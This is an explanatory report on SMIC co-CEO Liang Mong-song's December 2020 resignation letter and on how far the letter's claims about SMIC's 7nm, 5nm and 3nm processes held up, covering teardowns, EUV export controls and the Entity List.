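# Liang Mong-song's December 2020 resignation letter and its claims about SMIC's 7nm process

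## What the letter said and what happened at SMIC afterwards

In December 2020 Liang Mong-song, co-chief executive of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, told the company's board in writing that he intended to resign. The board had not consulted him about its plan to appoint a new vice chairman, Chiang Shang-yi, who had once been Liang's superior at a rival firm. Within hours a text of the statement was circulating on Chinese websites. Most of it is a personal grievance, but one paragraph describes progress on China's most advanced chipmaking. Liang wrote that SMIC had finished developing a 7nm process and could begin risk production in April 2021. Risk production means the first runs on a new process, before anyone has shown that enough of the chips work and last. He said SMIC had also started on the hardest parts of 5nm and 3nm.

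SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The largest foundry in the world is Taiwan's TSMC. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, and foundries name each one by a figure such as 14nm or 7nm. Smaller figures mean newer generations that fit more circuitry into the same area, but the figure no longer measures any one feature of the chip. Companies use the labels loosely. SMIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), for example, groups 38nm, 40nm and 45nm processes under "45 nanometer".

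Foundries print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light, and foundries have to expose the same layer several times to print the finest patterns with it, which adds cost and chances for error. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, and needs fewer exposures. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and SMIC has received none.

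### Liang and Chiang

Both men built their reputations at TSMC. Chiang ran its research and development from 1997 and retired at the end of 2013 as co-chief operating officer, according to the biography in SMIC's *Appointment of Executive Director, Vice Chairman and Member of Strategic Committee* (2020). Liang worked under him and led development of the 130nm process. When Chiang first retired, in 2006, Liang hoped for one of the top research posts but did not get it. He later went to Samsung and helped it move directly from 28nm to 14nm, which won Samsung orders for an iPhone processor.

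TSMC sued Liang. According to Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, the suit began after Liang sent Chiang birthday wishes from a Samsung email address and Chiang alerted TSMC. The court did not find that Liang had leaked secrets, but it barred him from working for Samsung before 2016. In 2017, SMIC hired him as co-chief executive alongside Zhao Haijun.

Chiang was already on SMIC's board at that point, as an independent non-executive director from December 2016 to June 2019. So the two had both been at SMIC for more than a year and a half without falling out publicly. In December 2020, Chiang was to return at a higher rank, as an executive director second only to the chairman, Zhou Zixue.

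### The text, in order

uSMART's *中芯國際回應聯合CEO梁孟松提交辭呈* (2020), a brokerage site's copy of a report by the newspaper Star Market Daily, includes the full Chinese text of Liang's letter. Liang begins by telling the directors he knows they have a very important appointment to decide that day. He says that US pressure on SMIC is seriously threatening its work on advanced processes, and that the proposal before them is bound to affect the company's prospects.

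Liang then turns to his own record, writing that he had almost never taken leave in more than three years, "over 1,000 days". He says he had not let the board down even in June 2019, which he calls the most dangerous moment of his life but does not explain. He says he had completed five generations of technology, from 28nm to 7nm, a job that would take an ordinary company ten years or more. He credits the more than 2,000 engineers he led, who worked day and night, and the past trust of the chairman and directors. He adds that he had come to mainland China to do something for its high-end chips, not for high office or high pay.

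The next two sentences of the letter give the state of SMIC's processes, as follows.

| Process | Status in the letter |
|---|---|
| 28nm, 14nm, 12nm and N+1 | In volume production, that is, regular manufacture for customers (规模量产) |
| 7nm | Development complete; risk production possible from April 2021 |
| 5nm and 3nm | Work on the eight most critical and difficult technologies under way; full development to wait for EUV machines |

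N+1 is SMIC's name for its first process beyond 14nm and 12nm. The list adds up to Liang's "five generations" only if N+1 and 7nm are counted separately, which greatly affects what the 7nm claim meant. The letter gives no figure for yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) or monthly wafer capacity, and it names no customer.

The Chinese phrase in the last row of the table, 有序展開, means that the work had begun and was proceeding in an orderly way. In an early English article, Zafar wrongly said that SMIC had "completed" the eight technologies, although the translation further down the same article says only that they "have also been carried out in an orderly manner".

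Liang then writes that he seems to have met his short-term goals ahead of expectations. He says the chairman phoned him on the morning of Wednesday 9 December to tell him that Chiang would become vice chairman. Liang had known nothing about it and was astonished. He felt deeply that he was no longer respected or trusted. He supposed that the board no longer needed him to keep fighting for the company's future, and thought he could rest for a while.

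Liang wrote that he would "formally" submit his resignation after the board and the shareholders' meeting had approved Chiang. In return, he wanted the company to evaluate his three years' work fully and fairly and to let him appeal the result. He denied wanting to influence the vote. He asked the board secretary, Guo Guangli, to put the statement in the minutes.

### What kind of document it was

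In his letter, Liang told the directors before they voted on Chiang's appointment that he would resign. Much of the coverage instead said he quit in reaction to the appointment. The board approved Chiang the same day. Liang abstained, and SMIC recorded that he gave no reason, though he gave one in the letter.

It is less clear what Liang meant by his second condition, the shareholders' approval. SMIC appointed Chiang only until the 2021 annual general meeting, where shareholders could re-elect him, and it later set that meeting for 25 June 2021. If Liang had that vote in mind, his formal resignation was not due for six months. But SMIC also held an extraordinary general meeting on 15 December itself, and Star Market Daily reported that Liang offered to resign there and that Zhou did not accept on the spot. 李 (2020), in *芯片龍頭人事“地震”,公司A股大跌7.05%*, a report for the Shanghai Securities News, instead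 cites a person close to SMIC who said that Liang handed in his resignation at the board meeting. The letter fits the second account better, since Liang addresses the directors in it and asks for it to be included in the board's minutes.

Nobody ever authenticated the letter in full. It began to circulate late on 15 December, and a Reuters story carried as Business Recorder's *SMIC says board aware co-CEO Liang intends to resign* (2020) described it as "purportedly from Liang". Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg could reach him. The next day, SMIC said in *有關執行董事及聯合首席執行官可能辭任的公告及復牌* (2020) that its board had seen the media reports, knew of Liang's "conditional" intention to resign, and was checking with him what he intended. The company neither confirmed nor denied the text and did not address its technical claims.

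Still, there is fairly good evidence that the letter is genuine. It would be odd for SMIC to call the resignation "conditional" unless it had seen something like the published text, in which the resignation does depend on a condition. The source who spoke to 李 also endorsed the passage about five generations in three years, and compared SMIC's pace favourably with TSMC's. Guo Guangli was indeed the board secretary, though anyone could have looked that up. One small mismatch counts against the letter's authenticity, as it dates Liang's appointment to November 2017, while SMIC had announced it on 16 October. None of this shows whether the letter's claims about SMIC's processes were true.

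### The market's reaction

SMIC's shares stopped trading in Hong Kong at 9:04 a.m. on 16 December, at the company's request, and resumed at 1 p.m. In Shanghai they traded through the morning. At their lowest that day, the shares were down about twice as much as at the close, so reports written at different hours give very different figures. The table's figures for 16 December come from Lai (2020), *SMIC’s Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit*, and those for the next day come from Caixin's *Boardroom Shakeup Hits Chipmaker SMIC’s Shares* (2020).

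| Market | Lowest point, 16 December | Close, 16 December | Change, 17 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | −9.8% | −5.5% (55.20 yuan) | +1.5% |
| Hong Kong | −9.6% | −4.9% (HK$20.20) | +3.7% |

Bloomberg's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reported that analysts at the research firm Bernstein credited SMIC's recent technical progress directly to Liang. They expected Liang's departure to hurt SMIC more than Chiang's arrival would help, because Chiang's role as vice chairman was advisory.

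Liang's resignation was not the only cause of that week's fall in SMIC's shares. They had already dropped 3.8% on the Tuesday, before the letter surfaced late that day. The Trump administration had barred Americans from investing in companies it linked to China's military, and the Pentagon had put SMIC on its list of such companies. The index compilers MSCI, Nasdaq and S&P Dow Jones were dropping the stock, which forces funds that track their indexes to sell. On the Tuesday evening SMIC also disclosed a securities lawsuit in California.

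SMIC's Hong Kong share price fell further after the US government put the company on its Entity List on 18 December, reaching a low of HK$18.22. By 31 December it had recovered to HK$22.1, its level before the letter, according to Zafar in *SMIC Shares Reverse Losses As Company Seemingly Retains Disgruntled CEO*.

### Who wanted Chiang, and for what

SMIC never said what Chiang would do there. Accounts differ on who brought him back. According to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020), the board invited him when it heard that he had left Hongxin, a Wuhan chip start-up that ran out of money before it made anything. Chandler and McGregor (2021), summarising a Financial Times investigation in *Beijing’s quest for chip independence is made in Taiwan*, attribute the decision to Zhao, the other co-chief executive. They also write that Liang's letter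 blamed Zhao for failing to consult him, but the published text does not mention Zhao. The only person it describes as telling Liang anything, or failing to, is the chairman. Both accounts of Chiang's return could be true, since the board could have invited him at Zhao's urging.

Insiders told Caixin that Liang frequently clashed with both Zhou and Zhao, that this was an open secret in the company, and that the marketing department found him inflexible and aloof. 李 (2020) describes Zhou more favourably in *中芯国际版权力的游戏*, an article for the Chinese outlet Leida Finance, reporting that there had been several earlier rumours that Liang would leave over Zhao and that Zhou had smoothed things over each time. If so, the telephone call of 9 December came from the man who had until then kept Liang in the company, which may help explain its effect.

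The personal quarrel reflected an underlying question about what SMIC should spend its effort on. The company could keep shrinking its process, from 14nm to 7nm and beyond, with largely imported equipment. Or it could focus on advanced packaging, which joins separate pieces of silicon into one component, and in particular on chiplets, small chips that a designer combines in place of one large one. This approach requires less advanced lithography, so it looked attractive to a company that could not buy the best machines.

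Chiang told an interviewer that advanced packaging and chiplets fascinated him, and that he had come to the mainland partly to pursue them and partly to help SMIC become a world-class company. A person close to the board told Caixin that some major stakeholders had suggested chiplets years earlier, but that Liang, intent on 7nm, had paid the idea little attention. By the end of 2020, observers quoted in the same article thought his pursuit of the most advanced technology was impractical for a company under sanctions.

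It is uncertain how far this drove the appointment. The strategic account comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke after the dispute became public, and at least some of them seem to have sided against Liang. The letter doesn't mention packaging. In it, Liang objected to how he learned of the appointment and to what he thought it meant about his standing. Global Times' *SMIC shares sink after leadership shift, likely to hurt client confidence* (2020) quotes Zhang Yi, who runs a market research firm, as saying that people tended to read the resignation as a disagreement over strategy and not as a personal conflict. Judging by the letter alone, it is at least as natural to read the resignation as a personal conflict.

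### Liang stays, Chiang goes

Liang's resignation never took effect. On 31 December, SMIC's *辭任獨立非執行董事的公告* (2020) announced that an independent director, Cong Jingsheng, was leaving over recent US actions against the company. It still listed Liang as co-chief executive, alongside Chiang as vice chairman, but this showed only that Liang had not left yet. Stronger evidence came in early 2021, when he and Zhao issued a joint statement on the fourth-quarter results. Verdict later reported that he had withdrawn the letter, and Caixin's *Vice Chairman of Top Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Abruptly Quits* (2021) reported that he had stayed "after rounds of negotiations". The terms the two sides agreed on are not public.

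Liang may have stayed for the money. Citing SMIC's 2020 annual report, published on 31 March 2021, Ye (2021) reported in *Semiconductor giant SMIC rewards senior Taiwanese executive with hefty compensation* that his pay had risen to US$1.53 million, from US$341,000 in 2019. That is an increase of about 350%, not the 450% given in the article. Liang also received 259,800 shares and a flat worth 22.5 million yuan (US$3.4 million). SMIC did not explain the rise and declined to comment on it.

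The dates make it doubtful that SMIC gave Liang all this to persuade him to stay. The package is in the 2020 accounts, and only sixteen days of that year remained after the board meeting. The headline of Wccftech's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest* (2021) puts the purchase of the flat before the letter. If that is right, SMIC had been trying to keep him happy for some time before the telephone call undid the effort.

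Chiang resigned as vice chairman and left the board on 11 November 2021, after eleven months, to spend more time with his family. He told the South China Morning Post that he had no plans beyond retirement. Zhou had already stepped down as chairman in September, citing his health. Liang left the board on the same day as Chiang but remained co-chief executive. SMIC said he wanted to concentrate on that job, according to *SMIC Management Shakeup Continues* (Patterson, 2021). Two other directors left the board with them. The shares fell about 4% in both markets the next day, although business was booming and the company had just reported quarterly revenue of US$1.42 billion.

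Michael Orme, an analyst at GlobalData, thought the departures had ended the argument over strategy. He told Verdict that one faction at SMIC wanted to consolidate existing processes and develop packaging, while the other wanted to push below 14nm. He thought the second had probably won, "quite probably with Beijing approval". This is plausible, since the advocate of packaging had left and the advocate of 7nm still had his job. But Orme was inferring this from who left, and Liang also lost some formal power in the reshuffle because he no longer had a vote on the board.

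Liang has kept the job since. In 2024 his pay was about US$1.95 million and Zhao's about US$1.98 million, according to Webb-site's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation*, which by then listed neither man as a director. Liang now rarely appears in public and no longer regularly attends the company's results briefings. Zhao presented the third-quarter figures in November 2026. SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from October, said that SMIC's latest half-year report still listed Liang among the senior management and showed a grant to him of more than 80,000 restricted share units that April. *TIME* magazine had recently put him on its 2026 list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

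## What "development of 7nm is complete" meant, and whether it was true

A foundry can truthfully say, as Liang did of 7nm, that it has finished developing a process long before it can make many working chips at a price customers will pay.

### From development to volume production

SMIC described its production stages in its 2020 annual report. It first makes a small trial batch of a customer's design. If the packaged samples work and meet the market's requirements, SMIC moves to risk production, in which its engineers raise the yield and expand capacity. It starts mass production once the results reach the required standard.

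SMIC does not define "development complete" there. The phrase most naturally means that the engineers have settled the sequence of manufacturing steps and the rules that chip designers must follow, and that test chips work. An outsider can infer little from it about yield, because much of the improvement in yield comes later. They can infer little about cost either, because if half the chips on a wafer fail, each good one costs twice as much as it would if they all worked.

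Risk production shows a bit more, since a customer has supplied a real design and the samples have passed their tests. But output is small and the yield is still changing. Volume production means the yield has met the foundry's own standard, which the foundry rarely publishes. Output can still be small. SMIC said 14nm had "entered mass production" in the last quarter of 2019, when 14nm brought in 1% of revenue, or US$7.69 million according to CnTechPost (2020), a Chinese technology news site.

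In its *2018 Annual Report*, TSMC planned to start risk production of 5nm in the second quarter of 2019 and volume production in 2020. At that pace, a process that entered risk production in April 2021 would reach the last step, volume production, in about the spring of 2022.

### Which process Liang called 7nm

SMIC's processes from 14nm onwards use FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, which the gate controls from three sides. SMIC called 14nm and 12nm its first FinFET generation and N+1 its second. The names N+1 and N+2 did not commit the company to any figure in nanometres.

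Liang explained both names to analysts in February 2020, according to SMIC's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Compared with SMIC's 14nm process, N+1 improved performance by 20% and cut power consumption by 57%. Liang called N+1 "very close to 7" in power and scaling but worse in performance, since a 7nm process usually improved performance by about 35%. SMIC had designed N+1 for low-cost products, and it needed about ten fewer masks (the stencils that carry the circuit patterns) than a normal 7nm process.

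In the February transcript, logic circuits also shrink "to 63%" of their former area and whole chips "to 55%". "To" is probably a slip for "by", the word in the November call's transcript. Logic normally shrinks more than the rest of a chip, and "to" would mean that it shrank less. A 63% cut in area means about 2.7 times as much logic fits in the same space.

Liang said N+2 would match N+1 in power and scaling but differ in performance and cost more. SMIC planned to make both without EUV at first, then move a few layers of N+2 to EUV once it had the machines.

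The "7nm" in the letter is therefore probably N+2. The count of five generations and the schedule both suggest this. In November 2020, Liang told analysts that N+1 was already "entering small volume risk production", according to SMIC's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2020), so he would hardly have promised the board in December that the same process could enter risk production the following April. N+2 was also meant to fix the only shortcoming Liang saw in N+1 relative to 7nm.

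SMIC's public position in 2020 also fits this reading. AnandTech's *SMIC N+1* reported that the company wanted to make clear that N+1 was not a 7nm technology, and Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, blamed SMIC's favourable comparisons for incorrect reports that the company was preparing a 7nm process. The reading is still an inference, because Liang doesn't mention N+2 in the letter and others used the labels differently. CnTechPost, for example, described N+1 and N+2 as the low-power and high-performance versions of 7nm.

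### Was N+1 in volume production?

The best outside evidence on N+1 before the letter came from Innosilicon, a chip design company in Zhuhai. In October 2020 it announced the "world-first tapeout success" on N+1 and said the chip had passed all its function tests at the first attempt (Innosilicon, 2020). Tape-out strictly means sending a finished design to the factory, but Innosilicon was evidently describing a chip it had received back and tested. This difference in usage may explain why Liang had dated N+1's first tape-out earlier, to the end of 2019.

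The announcement supports the claim that N+1 could make a working chip, but it does not show that SMIC could make that chip in quantity. CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020) noted that a successful tape-out means devices meet their targets in the laboratory, while mass production also depends on factors such as reliability. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 ‘7 nm’ Chip* suggested that mass production might be a year away.

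Liang's December letter listed N+1 among the processes in volume production, which contradicts what he had told analysts in November. The English versions of that remark vary, perhaps because Liang made it in Chinese, but none of them describes volume production. *Buoyed by Q3, SMIC shrugs off US curbs* (Cheng, 2020) quoted him as saying that N+1 had "entered a small-volume market", and Gizmochina's *SMIC commences small scale trial production of its second gen N+1 process* (2020) put it a stage earlier.

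At the end of March 2021, SMIC told shareholders that its second FinFET generation "has entered into risk production", while the first was in mass production. By SMIC's own definitions, then, the letter overstated how far N+1 had come, even allowing for any progress between mid-November and mid-December 2020. Liang may simply have put four processes under one heading while arguing for his record. His sentence on 7nm is more careful, since it separates development from production.

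### How to make a 7nm chip without EUV

The most advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm and put water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Engineers measure how closely a machine can print lines by the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch for a single exposure is 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture, 1.35 on these machines, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k depends on the printing method and cannot fall below 0.25. This gives a limit of about 72nm, though in practice foundries stay nearer 80nm.

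A 7nm-class process needs finer lines than that. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares SMIC's newest process with N+2. Its percentages imply that N+2 has a pitch of about 40nm in its lowest layer of wiring, 42nm in the next two and 63nm between transistor gates, all too small to print with a single exposure.

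Foundries get round the limit with multiple patterning, which builds up a fine pattern from coarser ones. The simplest way is to split the pattern between two masks and print one half in the gaps of the other. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres. For dense parallel lines, foundries often use self-aligned double patterning, which avoids this problem for the lines themselves:

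1. The machine prints temporary lines at a pitch that it can manage, such as 80nm.
2. Other equipment coats the lines and the gaps between them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching step removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line.
4. A further step dissolves the temporary lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls of film, so the pitch is now 40nm.
5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the pattern into the layer below, and extra exposures cut the lines to length where the circuit needs a gap.

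Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the walls as the new temporary lines, halves the pitch again. This is called quadruple patterning, and foundries need it for the fins of 7nm transistors, which are little more than 30nm apart.

Every repetition adds depositions, etches and often masks, so a wafer spends longer in the factory. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* gives better yield and shorter cycle time as the reasons for using EUV in N6, a later process in its 7nm family.

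But TSMC's first 7nm process, N7, did not use EUV. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* describes N7 as the industry's first available 7nm technology and the later N7+ as TSMC's first EUV process in volume production. N7 set company records for how fast TSMC reduced defects and raised output, and it made up 22% of TSMC's revenue by the first quarter of 2019. So the lack of EUV machines was no reason to dismiss Liang's claim, and a 7nm process using DUV need not have poor yield. Outsiders needed to see a chip to know whether SMIC could do the same.

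### The bitcoin miner

The first candidate was a bitcoin-mining chip sold by MinerVa Semiconductor. On 5 April 2021 Compute North, an American provider of cryptocurrency computing services, advertised a MinerVa machine with "the latest SMIC 7nm chip" and said the machine had previously been available only to private industrial clients. Asia Times drew attention to this notice more than a year later, when the chip became news. If Compute North was right, SMIC must have made the first of these chips before April 2021. This fits Liang's account of N+1 in November 2020, including his remark that its main use would be high-performance computing, a category in which foundries often include mining chips.

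SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reports that MinerVa gave July 2021 as the start of production, and describes the process as being in mass production. This gives little indication of how many chips SMIC made. The chip is only 19.3 mm², and each miner holds 360 of them. A 300mm wafer has room for more than 3,000, so even at a poor yield SMIC could have supplied a thousand miners from a few hundred wafers.

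In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, published its findings on an SMIC chip it had bought on the open market. It was cautious at first. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" and that the chip might lead to "a true 7nm process". Most processors keep data close at hand in a type of memory called SRAM, so a 7nm process for general use has to shrink the SRAM cells as well as the logic. A bitcoin miner repeats one calculation and needs very little memory. TechInsights saw evidence that SMIC had shrunk the logic but not the memory, and thought the chip was a low-volume stepping stone.

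There was some doubt over whether even the logic counted as 7nm. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had generally considered SMIC's process after 14nm to be closer to 10nm. TechInsights then compared the chip with other companies' processes and rejected this view. Clarke reported in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that it based its conclusion on the height and width of the standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic. Their size put SMIC in the same group as the 7nm-class processes of TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

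SMIC's fins, gates and wires were spaced further apart than in some of those processes, so fewer transistors fit in a given area. Clarke also noted that TechInsights' public documents left out the pitch of the first metal layer, one of the main measurements engineers use to compare processes. The classification is reasonable, but N+1 is towards the less dense end of the group.

TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* also reported many similarities to TSMC's 7nm. SemiAnalysis went further, saying the first images suggested "a close copy". SMIC had hired many people from TSMC, and foundries working with similar machines can arrive at similar solutions. The similarities alone therefore don't show how they came about, and they have no bearing on whether the process worked.

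In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for TechInsights, Abt explained that a teardown shows a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made them. The chip is therefore not evidence that SMIC managed without Western equipment in general, and the title of the comparison is misleading in that respect.

Sources have disagreed on whether this process was SMIC's N+1 or N+2. SemiAnalysis called it N+2 in July 2022 but now describes the chips it reported then as N+1. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it N+1. TechInsights also settled on N+1, the name it used in its detailed comparison with other 7nm processes.

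If Liang's "7nm" was N+2, the miner is not evidence that its development was complete. The miner shows that N+1, which SMIC had declined to call 7nm, was good enough for an independent laboratory to call it 7nm.

### The Huawei phone

Evidence for N+2 came from the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei began selling on 29 August 2023. TechInsights concluded from distinctive features on its processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made the chip. The chip's circuitry was finer than that of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than that of 5nm chips, and measurements of the fins, gates and lower wiring matched 7nm. TechInsights identified the process as N+2.

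The Kirin 9000S was a much harder test than the miner because it combines a phone's main processor with a 5G modem and needs the dense memory that the miner lacked. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes it as the first commercial chip TechInsights had found that supported a full system, including embedded SRAM, and was made by a Chinese foundry on a process this advanced without EUV. CSIS judged Huawei's design to be at least as good as the best Western phone chips of the 7nm era.

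Huawei's chip is also 107 mm², more than five times the size of MinerVa's, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. SMIC's defect rate is not public, but if a wafer had one fatal defect for every two square centimetres, scattered at random, about 91% of chips the size of MinerVa's would have no fatal defects, compared with about 59% of chips the size of Huawei's.

N+2 also has a somewhat low density for a 7nm process. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, its memory cells were unusually large for the class. A standard cell also takes up about 16% more area on N+2 than on TSMC's N6, based only on their figures for cell height and gate spacing. These differences matter for cost, but they are too small to take N+2 out of the 7nm class. Liang was right on the main point, that SMIC could develop 7nm without EUV.

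### The promises against the evidence

| Claim in December 2020 | First public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14nm in volume production | SMIC reported revenue from it for the last quarter of 2019 | Confirmed, though on a small scale at first |
| N+1 in volume production | Miner on sale in April 2021; in production from July 2021, by its maker's account; TechInsights' teardown in July 2022 | The process was real, but SMIC still described it as in risk production in March 2021 |
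| 7nm (probably N+2) fully developed | Huawei's phone in August 2023, and TechInsights' teardown soon afterwards | Process confirmed; nobody outside can check that SMIC had finished it by December 2020 |
| 7nm risk production possible from April 2021 | None | Cannot be checked |

Liang's April date was for the start of production on what was probably a different process from N+1. The machines on sale on 5 April 2021 contained finished N+1 chips, so Compute North's notice of that day does not prove that SMIC met the date.

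Working backwards from the phone doesn't show when SMIC finished development either. Liang told analysts in November 2020 that customers needed a year to a year and a half to get from design to production on an advanced process, so Huawei must have had usable design rules for N+2 by about the summer of 2022. SMIC could have finished development in December 2020, as Liang said, or a year later.

Liang gave no date for volume production of 7nm, so the phone was not late by the letter's terms. It was slow by TSMC's standard, arriving more than a year after the spring of 2022. A shortage of equipment was probably not the whole reason, because SMIC had idle machines. SMIC's *Earnings Call Transcript* shows that by February 2021 the company had reached its target capacity of 15,000 FinFET wafers a month but was using relatively little of it. US rules had cut it off from Huawei, a major customer,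 the previous September. CSIS thought that in 2021 SMIC mainly needed more experience running the machines it already had to make more complex 7nm chips.

SMIC's accounts don't show whether it sold 7nm chips in the period between the letter and the phone. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, the company stopped disclosing the share of sales from its FinFET processes in 2020 and stopped breaking down revenue by node altogether in early 2022.

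## The 5nm and 3nm claim and the missing EUV machines

Liang wrote one sentence about 5nm and 3nm, stating that work on the eight most difficult technologies had begun and that full development would wait for EUV machines. He called 7nm development complete, so by his own account the two newer nodes were far behind it. He didn't name the eight technologies or say how far SMIC had got with any of them, so outsiders can't check that part, though they can check what happened with the EUV machines.

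### How "begun" became "completed"

Zafar wrote that the eight technologies were "completed" and that production now depended on EUV machines. But in the translation he printed, which he credits to the Chinese outlet STCN, full development has to wait for the machines. He had put the sentence about the eight technologies in bold.

The translation's phrase "carried out," which can mean "completed," may have caused the first mistake. The mistake matters because someone who read only the summary would have thought SMIC was close to making 3nm chips, which TSMC did not produce in volume until the end of 2022.

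### Why EUV matters more below 7nm

Double patterning with DUV can reach a pitch of about 40nm in practice, which is just small enough for the finest wiring of a 7nm-class chip. At smaller pitches, a foundry using DUV has to use quadruple patterning for wiring as well as for fins.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5nm, and the optics in ASML's standard machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33. The formula that gives a limit of 72nm for a single DUV exposure gives about 20nm for EUV. Foundries stay well above this limit too, but one EUV exposure can replace a sequence of DUV exposures, coatings and etches.

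Alignment also gets harder as the lines get finer. At a pitch of 32nm, a wire and the gap beside it might each be 16nm wide, so a cut that lands 4nm out of place is off by a quarter of the wire's width. Extra steps also lower yield. If a process needs 30 of them and each ruins 0.5% of the chips, the foundry loses about 14% of its output.

Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, acknowledged the cost of multiple patterning in an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). He thought the technique was better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer products.

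None of this makes a 5nm process physically impossible with DUV. When Liang said 5nm depended on EUV machines, he was describing how SMIC planned to develop it, which was probably also the only way he thought worth paying for.

### The machine that never came

SMIC had tried to buy an EUV machine well before the letter. Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* cites a Nikkei Asian Review report that SMIC ordered one from ASML in April 2018. ASML never named its Chinese customer. The Dutch government granted an export licence that year, and the United States began a campaign to stop the sale.

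Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how Washington tried to stop the sale. US rules could require a licence for a foreign product if American components made up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited ASML's machine and found it below the threshold, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch instead. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. The Dutch export licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July, during a visit to the White House, Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

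The licence had lapsed almost eighteen months before Liang wrote that SMIC was only waiting for the machines, and he gave the directors no reason to expect a new one. SMIC's plan to use EUV had been real, though. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been about to ship EUV machines to China and that SMIC intended to develop its EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre. ASML told Reuters in 2025 that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

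### The Entity List decision

On 18 December 2020, three days after the board meeting, the US government added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List, citing links to China's military. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell SMIC anything that fell under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) sets a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, "including extreme ultraviolet technology". Officials would decide on licences for everything else case by case.

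In a stock exchange filing on 20 December, *Announcement in Relation to Inclusion in the Entity List* (2020), SMIC said it expected no material harm to its short-term operations or finances, but a "material adverse effect" on research and on building capacity at 10nm and below. Five days earlier, Liang had been confident about two of those nodes, telling the board that 7nm was ready for risk production in April and that 5nm lacked only the machines. The two statements can both be true, because a company may finish developing a process and still struggle to equip a factory for it.

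The rule turned out to be weaker for 7nm than SMIC feared. CSIS traced the weakness to the word "uniquely". Nearly all the equipment that can make chips at 10nm and below can also make them at 14nm and above, and industry sources say foundries in some cases reuse more than 90% of their equipment between such nodes. A supplier could therefore truthfully state in its application that a machine was not uniquely required for 7nm, and the Commerce Department frequently approved the sale. Some American companies also made equipment in Singapore or Malaysia that did not count as US-origin, so they did not always have to apply.

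Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. That figure is the value of what suppliers had permission to sell and doesn't measure how much SMIC bought. Industry sources told CSIS that from August 2021 officials denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced factories.

EUV machines were almost the only thing the listing definitely blocked, and even that changed little, because SMIC had already been refused them in the Netherlands.

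Two Republicans in Congress, Michael McCaul and Marco Rubio, objected to the wording at once. In a letter of 21 December, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), they cited public comments by TSMC to argue that SMIC could reuse tools from older generations for nearly 95% of what it needed below 10nm. They wanted the Commerce Department to move the threshold to 16nm and to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing".

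Their reading of the rule was largely right, and CSIS reached much the same conclusion nearly three years later. They were less fair to SMIC's filing. They cited the lack of short-term harm as proof that the listing was ineffective, but left out the harm SMIC predicted at 10nm and below. In October 2022 the Biden administration adopted much broader controls, aimed at logic chips of 14nm or 16nm or more advanced.

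### N+3 without EUV

SMIC kept shrinking its process with DUV. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. STEEL Team and colleagues later compared it with a TSMC chip made on N6, which uses EUV. Some of the figures below are calculated from their percentages.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
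|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |
| Pitch of the next layer | 42nm | 38nm | 57nm |
| Pitch of the layer after that | 42nm | 40nm | 40nm |
| Spacing between gates | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |

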